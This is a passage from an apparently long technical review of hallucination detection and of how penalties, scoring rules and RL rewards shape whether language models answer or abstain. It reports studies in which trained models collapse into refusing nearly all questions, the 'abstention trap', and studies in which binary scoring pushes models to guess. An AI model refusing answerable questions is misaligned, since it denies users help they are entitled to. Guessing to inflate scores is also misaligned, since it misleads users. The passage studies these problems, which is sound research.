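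Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether detectors trained on one subject work on others, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a detector for each of six subjects, using small sets of neurons whose activity predicts errors. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used in training but only 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination mechanisms, which goes further than this evidence. The "subjects" included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code, where errors are often not hallucinations in the usual sense. The tasks also required different kinds of answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also reports poor transfer between three question sets, and suggests differences in answer format and type of error as a likely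 reason.

Probes transfer better between tasks that are more alike. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on short answers, those trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on short ones. Probes trained on short answers did worse when tested on long answers, scoring about 0.10 below probes trained on long ones. Developers who train probes on trivia questions because they are easy to label should therefore expect weaker results on the long answers that chatbots usually write.

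Probes transfer well between models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models and tested it on text written by the other four. The AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses one model's activations to check another's grounded answers, and likewise finds that detection doesn't require access to the model that wrote them. Its probe scored 0.894 on all answers together but 0.859 when averaged over types of task. The overall score is higher because some types contain more hallucinations than others, so a probe can raise its overall score by recognising the type.

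If a probe in one model detects made-up claims almost as well in another model's text as in its own model's text, it can't depend mainly on a signal that exists only inside the model that wrote the text. It probably detects that a claim doesn't fit what the probed model has learned. Models may still have some self-knowledge, since Kadavath and colleagues found that two models of similar ability were each somewhat better at predicting which questions they could answer themselves than which the other could answer.

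### Errors that don't look uncertain

All the methods that rely on uncertainty assume that a wrong answer will vary between samples or have a low probability. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that break this assumption. It compares a model's most likely answer with 15 sampled answers and calls an error self-consistent if all 16 mean the same thing. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

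The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four models on two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy failed partly by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors whose sampled answers all agreed. It often scored below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, which made them look more suspicious than the errors. The probes' decline is more informative, since they don't measure agreement directly. A second model helped because models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

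Combining several measures of how much a model's sampled answers vary doesn't help detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the error will look normal on all of them. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines four such measures, each of which works well on some models and question sets and badly on others. The method compares each new score with scores from questions the model answers correctly. If only 9 of 999 such questions score at least as high, the new score gets a p-value of (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01. The method flags a question if its p-values are low enough, with cutoffs chosen to limit the false-alarm rate.

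Models sometimes give confident wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with a different introduction. Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Such changes produced errors on about 4% to 14% of the questions the models had answered correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on average but missed many of these high-certainty errors, while probes were more consistent. Asking the question with several introductions could also reveal the contradiction, which repeating a single prompt would miss.

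Different wordings are less likely to help if the model learned a falsehood. A model that learned the knuckle-cracking misconception may repeat it every time, giving a semantic entropy of 0 and a p* of 1. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such errors. They designed it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which they call confabulations. (Kim and colleagues use that word for errors where no rewording produces the right answer.) A second model may not help with a common misconception either, because it probably learned from many of the same web pages.

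Facts that change after training cause the same problem. A model with outdated training data may name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host every time, and nothing in its activations can show that Paris has since hosted the Games. A probe could learn that questions containing "latest" are risky, but checking whether the answer has changed requires a current source.

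## What reward makes admitting ignorance the best choice?

Even with a perfect detector, the developer must still decide how many points to give for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Abstaining is a model's best choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough relative to the reward for a correct one. The most common way of scoring models deducts no points for a wrong answer.

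### When only correct answers earn credit

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday and has no idea what it is. Abstaining scores 0, while naming a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct and so earns about 0.003 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice on a question with a finite list of possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being correct, whatever the model believes about the question.

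Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to mark replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, but one that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets only 3 or 4, so an abstention could score lower than a hallucination. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks work this way, because a developer who makes a model more cautious will lower its headline scores.

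Improving a model doesn't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable regardless of the model's size or search ability. A model that gave every published birthday correctly could still raise its score by guessing the unpublished ones.

### Penalising wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If a model's best answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score for answering is

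q × 1 − (1 − q) × λ

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which rearranges to

q > λ / (1 + λ)

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the right-hand side Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected score for answering at 60% | Best choice |
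|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | abstain |

The net score on AA-Omniscience uses λ = 1, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest deducting half a point for a wrong answer in a future version, which would lower the required probability of being right to one in three.

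A developer can get the same behaviour by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. A model with probability q of being right earns q on average by answering, so answering is better when q is above t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version without changing which choice has the highest expected score. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues use the abstention version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess has to be more than 75% likely to be right to score more on average than abstaining.

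The two versions affect training differently, though, because the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 point in the abstention version and 4 points in the penalty version with λ = 3. Under a KL anchor, multiplying every reward by four has the same effect as making the anchor four times looser, so a developer who switches versions also has to adjust the anchor.

A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini had slightly more correct answers than GPT-5-mini but far more wrong ones. GPT-5-mini moves ahead when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.08 points. At a penalty of 1 point (λ = 1), both models score below zero and would have done better by refusing every question.

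Chow's rule describes the best choice for an agent that knows q, but training a model on these rewards may not teach it to follow the rule.

### Scoring a stated probability

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right. The reward then depends on the stated probability, and it should be highest on average when the model reports its true belief. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model loses

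(c − y)²

If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected loss is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is smallest, at zero, when c = q. The model therefore does best by stating exactly what it believes. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the losses are:

| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
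|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Squaring the difference between c and y matters because the absolute difference would reward exaggeration. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right, the model's average loss would be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%.

This approach lets the developer choose the threshold after training. Training with a fixed λ teaches a model one level of caution, but if the model states accurate probabilities, it can serve both a quiz app that shows every answer and a medical service that withholds any answer with a stated probability below 95%.

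However, the Brier score alone can reward a model for giving bad answers. If a model's answer has probability q of being correct and it reports that confidence honestly, its expected loss is q(1 − q), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. Suppose the model's best guess at what PGGB stands for has a 40% chance of being correct. Giving that guess and stating 40% loses 0.24 on average, while answering "banana" and stating 0% loses nothing. The problem arises on hard questions, where a developer most needs the model to try. Che and colleagues show that whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of being right, it can improve its score by making its answer slightly worse and honestly reporting the lower confidence.

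Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a correct answer, and use the result as a training reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²

With honest confidence, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q². This always rises with the chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With a point for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
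| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The 40% guess now earns 0.16 and "banana" earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a model does best under this reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness a weight above 1, because at a weight of exactly 1, a model that states 0% confidence earns 0 whether its answer is right or wrong. A right answer earns 1 point for correctness but loses 1 for the stated confidence, and a wrong answer earns nothing and loses nothing. A model that has learned to always state 0% would therefore gain nothing from better answers unless it also raised its confidence. With a weight of 2, a right answer at 0% confidence would earn 1 point and a wrong one would still earn 0.

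The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work in place of the Brier score. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is also lowest on average when c = q. But the penalty has no upper limit. A wrong answer loses 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. Even with 1 point added for correctness, an honest 40% guess has an expected reward of −0.27, while "banana" at 0% confidence gets 0. An answer must be about 65% likely to be right before giving it has the higher expected reward. A larger bonus for correctness lowers this threshold, but never to zero. Damani and colleagues show that their guarantee extends to proper scoring rules whose values stay within fixed limits.

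Accurate confidence isn't enough by itself either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question falsely and still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0% confidence each time. Some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so the developer may still need to set a confidence threshold below which the model withholds its answer.

### Why the right penalty is hard to know

If a correct answer is worth B to the user and a wrong one does harm H, both compared with getting no answer, then λ should equal H/B. For most questions the developer knows neither number. For example, two people may type the same question asking for a local politician's date of birth. One plans to check the answer in an official register, so a wrong date wastes only a minute, and even a guess with a 20% chance of being right may be useful. The other plans to print the date in an obituary, where the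 same guess could embarrass a newspaper.

The harm also depends on which wrong answer the model gives, but a single λ penalizes all wrong answers equally. If a lift can carry 1,000 kg, an answer of 800 kg is an inconvenience, while an answer of 1,500 kg could be dangerous.

In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does. It calls for more caution as the stakes rise from inconvenience or embarrassment to financial loss or physical harm, but attaches no numbers to these stakes. Its basic ranking puts a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, which is compatible with every λ above 0.

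Many replies don't fit those three categories. A model may say "I think it was 1987", or get the year right and the month wrong. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec therefore ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. One example concerns MD5 hashes, 32-character codes calculated from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model that knows it should give it, and adding "if I remember correctly" is a minor fault. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should recommend a tool that calculates it. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe" is a violation, and giving one with no qualification is worse.

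Ranking the five outcomes does almost nothing to determine how the model behaves. All three sets of rewards in the table follow OpenAI's order and give 1 for a confident right answer and 0 for no answer, but they lead to very different choices.

| Hedged right | Hedged wrong | Confident wrong | Abstain when | Hedge when | Answer flatly when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | below 33% | 33–60% | above 60% |
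| 0.9 | −1 | −9 | below 53% | 53–99% | above 99% |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −1 | below 50% | never | above 50% |

A model that is 90% sure of an answer should give it without hedging under the first and third sets, and hedge under the second. Under the third set, the model should never hedge, whatever its confidence, even though OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above no answer and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong answer.

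AA-Omniscience's net score gives partly correct answers 0, so a model that rounds a figure too far earns no more than one that refuses to answer. Abstentions also vary in how much effort precedes them. On a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI treats "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, but several failed attempts followed by an admission of failure as a minor issue. A reward of 0 for every abstention would give the model no reason to try first.

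A stated probability avoids some of these choices, since 60% and 90% are just different values of c. But OpenAI also tells its models not to express uncertainty as percentages unless someone asks. A developer who trained a model on the Brier score would then have to turn its percentages into phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and decide which range of percentages each phrase covers.

### Stating the penalty in the question

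Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. An open rubric doesn't show how much an error would harm a user, but it means the model doesn't have to guess the penalty used in the test. The test can then measure whether the model abstains more often when the stated penalty is larger.

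To see how this changes a developer's incentives, they tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on four models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also stated the credit for abstaining, with values equivalent to λ = 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives average scores without and with the consistency check.

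| Model | λ = 0, not stated | λ = 1, not stated | λ = 0, stated | λ = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. But the check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions answered wrongly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. On these figures, the check is worthwhile for Gemini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds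 about half a point, and at a smaller penalty for the other three models.

When models were told the scoring, the check helped every model at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while ordinary accuracy discourages them. The second column complicates this conclusion, because the check also raised every model's score when the test penalised errors without telling the model, so the penalty alone was enough for the check to improve scores. At λ = 0, the stated version also used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed, which explains why accuracy no longer fell. Kalai and colleagues could reasonably reply that a model can only switch procedures if it knows the scoring.

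Stating the penalty also helpfully changed the models' own behaviour. Without the check, Grok 4's score at λ = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once the prompt stated the scoring, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 instead answered more often when told to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so a leaderboard would have counted some of its caution as ignorance.

GPT-5-mini changed even more. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. But its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were correct, so most of its original abstentions were sensible.

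The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough at high stakes. At λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at λ = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, although the prompt had made clear that an answer wasn't worth giving if it was less than 75% likely to be right. Either the models overestimated how likely they were to be right, or their estimates were sound but they answered anyway. The experiment doesn't show which, so it's unclear whether training should improve the models' confidence estimates or their use of them.

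### Objections to penalties and open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess freely whenever a prompt mentions none. They suggest that tests without a stated rubric could score each question according to its real stakes, to measure whether a model can judge the severity of an error, but they note that different harms are difficult to assess. The business deploying a model can partly solve this problem, because it often knows the stakes even if its users don't mention them. A hospital, for example, could put a 95% threshold in the standing instructions that accompany every request. For an ordinary chatbot, it matters more whether practice with stated penalties makes a model more careful by default. The experiment didn't involve training, so it can't show this.

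Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, makes a different objection, that error penalties ignore how a model spreads its belief over the possible answers. He gives the example of two models that answer a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C:

| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
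| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

Both models favour C, so both earn 1 point whatever the penalty. But Model 1 puts most of the remaining probability on wrong answers, while Model 2 puts most of it on abstaining. Burns's alternative, the Distributional Correctness Score, is

(l_c × p_c − l_w × P_w) × (1 − p_idk)

where p_c is the probability of the correct answer, P_w the total probability of all wrong answers and p_idk the probability of "I don't know". The weights l_c and l_w are normally both 1. Model 1 then scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or −0.19, and Model 2 scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or +0.12.

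Burns tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which its accuracy was 68%. At least in small models, ordinary accuracy misses a lot of probability placed on wrong answers.

The objection is strong against tests that score only a model's top answer. It is weaker in reinforcement learning, which samples the model's replies according to their probabilities. There, an ordinary penalty of λ = 1 already separates the two models, because Model 1 would earn 0.40 − 0.59 = −0.19 on average and Model 2 would earn 0.40 − 0.21 = +0.19.

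Burns's score would also be a poor way to teach a model to report its probabilities honestly. Suppose a model believes that A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. Its expected score is 0.04 if it reports those figures, but 0.20 if it puts 100% on A. Error penalties push a model's answer probabilities towards certainty in the same way, which is a reason to train a separately stated confidence with a proper scoring rule.

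Burns says his score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. He argues that each question has a fixed answer, so the true probability of any option is 0 or 1, and asking a model for anything in between makes no sense. Damani and colleagues accept that the outcome is fixed once the model has answered, but note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. Their view is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because answers marked 70% can be right 70% of the time even though each one is either right or wrong.

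Burns's score also requires choosing a penalty, and Burns leaves the weights to be set according to where the model will be used. With l_c = 1 and l_w = λ, Chow's threshold applies exactly to a model that commits fully to one answer.

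## What happens when models are trained with a penalty for wrong answers?

Training with a penalty for wrong answers usually makes a model hallucinate less, but the model often gives fewer correct answers too, and in several experiments it learned to refuse nearly everything. Without this penalty, a model rewarded only for correct answers can lose any tendency it had to abstain.

### Rewarding only correct answers

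In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. Before and after training, they tested the models on problems that have no definite answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in one set before training and 8% afterwards.

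Many of the unanswerable problems were ordinary ones that another model, o3-mini, had edited. In one original, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number is 7. The edited version leaves out "starting with 1", so it has more than one solution. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers on the board and answered 37, but both 7 and 37 fit the average.

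Shi and colleagues restored refusals by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B then refused 73% of unanswerable mathematics problems instead of 1%, and 94% of unanswerable factual questions (such as "where are all aliens located?") instead of 1%. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by up to five percentage points, and by up to ten on one small set. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 36% to 25%.

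The result on factual questions is weaker than it looks, because Shi and colleagues tested factual refusals only on unanswerable questions and accuracy only on mathematics. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test. Recognising an unanswerable problem is also different from recognising a gap in one's knowledge. A model can find a missing premise by reading a problem carefully, but it can't tell from the question "What does PGGB stand for?" whether it has learned the answer.

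*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to questions about dates. When asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but it should have said there was no answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded "No Answer" on unanswerable questions made a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20% better at detecting them than fine-tuning alone did, but the model was still prone to overconfidence.

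### Adding a penalty

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to abstain on questions that do have answers. It used a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a binary reward that also gave −1 for an abstention. The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG.

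| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With documents, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With documents, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Without documents, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Without documents, binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Without documents, ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

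When the model was given documents, the ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half while correct answers increased. The binary reward produced about four percentage points more correct answers than the ternary reward, but twice as many wrong ones. The ternary reward also worked on three question sets that the model hadn't trained on. Across all four sets, wrong answers with documents fell from 54% to 19% on average.

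The model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher. On CRAG with documents, a reward of −0.5 led to 15% abstentions and 27% wrong answers, while a reward of 0.5 led to 34% abstentions and 16% wrong answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, the same rule they used in training. If an abstention were worth half as much as a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score about 52, and the model trained with a reward of 0 about 49.

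Smaller models can be much more sensitive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention reward r for two models on medical entrance exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
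|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10.3 / 41% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite began abstaining on most questions when the threshold rose above its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy was above every threshold tested, and it never stopped answering. The test had about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by up to ten points, but the increase in Granite's abstention rate from 7% to 78% is far too large to be due to chance.

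Even Qwen, when trained with an abstention reward of 0.3, lost about one correct answer for every wrong answer it avoided. Before training, it answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly when it could choose "I don't know". Losing correct answers at that rate is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

Jha and colleagues also had the opposite problem. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. They therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version was right on 35% of the problems and wrong on 26%, while the version without the extra step was right on 66% and wrong on 34%. The extra step thus reduced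 wrong answers by eight percentage points and correct answers by 31.

### How a model learns to refuse everything

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the collapse into refusal the "abstention trap". They trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same ternary reward as TruthRL on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. With batches of 64, the model was soon abstaining on every question. Learning then stopped because every reply to a question earned the same reward, so training had no better reply to reinforce.

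The trap depends partly on how training uses the reward. TruthRL and KARL both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the simpler method in the first section, it compares the rewards of several replies to the same question, but it then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, a step called group normalisation. The result, called the advantage, sets the push on each reply:

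advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model replies to a hard question eight times, giving seven wrong answers and one abstention. The average reward is −7/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8. The abstention's advantage is therefore

(7/8) / (√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

and each wrong answer's advantage is about −0.38. If the eighth reply had been a correct answer instead of an abstention, its advantage would also have been √7. Group normalisation removes the difference between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 when the other seven replies are all wrong.

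Gao and colleagues found that most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Training therefore pushed the model strongly and often towards abstaining before it had learned to answer better. Even when a group contains a correct answer, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. For example, with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the advantages are 2.33 for the correct answer, 0.90 for the abstention and −0.54 for each wrong answer.

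Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found an even more extreme collapse into abstention when they trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent, which searches Wikipedia several times before it answers. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. When abstaining also earned 0, the trained agent answered 49% of questions correctly. When abstaining earned 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of questions.

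With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being correct, so refusing everything was a poor choice for a model that could learn to answer half the questions. Group normalisation probably contributed to the refusals. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of √7 even though its reward is only 0.05. Refusing is also much easier than completing a search. An agent that had first learned from 5,000 example searches refused only 24% of questions, even when the reward for abstaining was 0.2.

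### Matching the reward to the question

KARL tries to avoid the trap by rewarding abstention only on questions the model seems unable to answer. If at least one reply in the group is correct, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no reply is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

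The table compares KARL with the ternary reward on Natural Questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

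Models trained with KARL gave more correct answers than those trained with the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL has the better balance, based on a reliability score that penalises both wrong answers and frequent abstention. On a score that instead subtracts one point for each wrong answer, KARL is slightly better for Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but worse for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

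KARL's rule encourages fairly risky guesses. When the other seven replies in a group of eight are all attempts, abstaining earns a higher reward on average only if the model's chance of being correct is below about 20%. KARL therefore suits a quiz app better than a medical service.

The mixture in the first stage matters too. When Gao and colleagues used the simpler reward for all the questions in that stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't restore abstention, because there were no abstentions to reward. Granite's training on mathematics problems failed for the same reason.

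Zhang and colleagues adjust the abstention reward gradually instead of switching between two values. Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often the model answers each training question correctly. If this share is p, the basic reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less rewarding.

| Chance of a correct answer | Abstention reward, γ = 1 | Abstention reward, γ = 0.2 |
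|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above 50% for γ = 1, or above about 25% for γ = 0.2. A further adjustment lowers the abstention reward when a batch contains more refusals than these estimates predict and raises it when there are fewer.

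With γ = 0.2, the agent that had learned from example searches answered 27.9% of questions wrongly, compared with 43.6% when abstaining earned nothing. Its correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, so the share of its answers that were correct rose from 56% to 66%. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 produced about as many wrong answers (27.3%) but only 48.8% correct ones, about four points fewer than when the reward was matched to the question. Zhang and colleagues tested only one model, and they warn that because models tend to know less about minority cultures and less common languages, this reward could teach them to refuse questions on those subjects more often.

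Raising the abstention reward on hard questions can also weaken what a model learns from its correct answers. *TIAR* (2026) considers an abstention reward of 1 − 2p. In the group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, p is 1/8, so the abstention would earn 0.75 instead of 0. This raises the average and spread of the group's rewards, so the correct answer's advantage falls from 2.33 to 1.88, while the abstention's rises from 0.90 to 1.57. In a test, the 1 − 2p reward reduced accuracy by 0.76% compared with the ternary reward. TIAR's method therefore adjusts the advantages directly.

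### Why the KL anchor may not prevent collapse

A KL anchor penalises a model for drifting from its starting version, so a developer might expect it to stop a model that used to answer almost everything from refusing almost everything. Che and colleagues prove that it can fail to do so. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability a, which depends on a number v through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If an answer has probability q of being correct, the reward pushes v by

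a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ]

and the anchor pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ by

k × a(1 − a) × (v − v₀)

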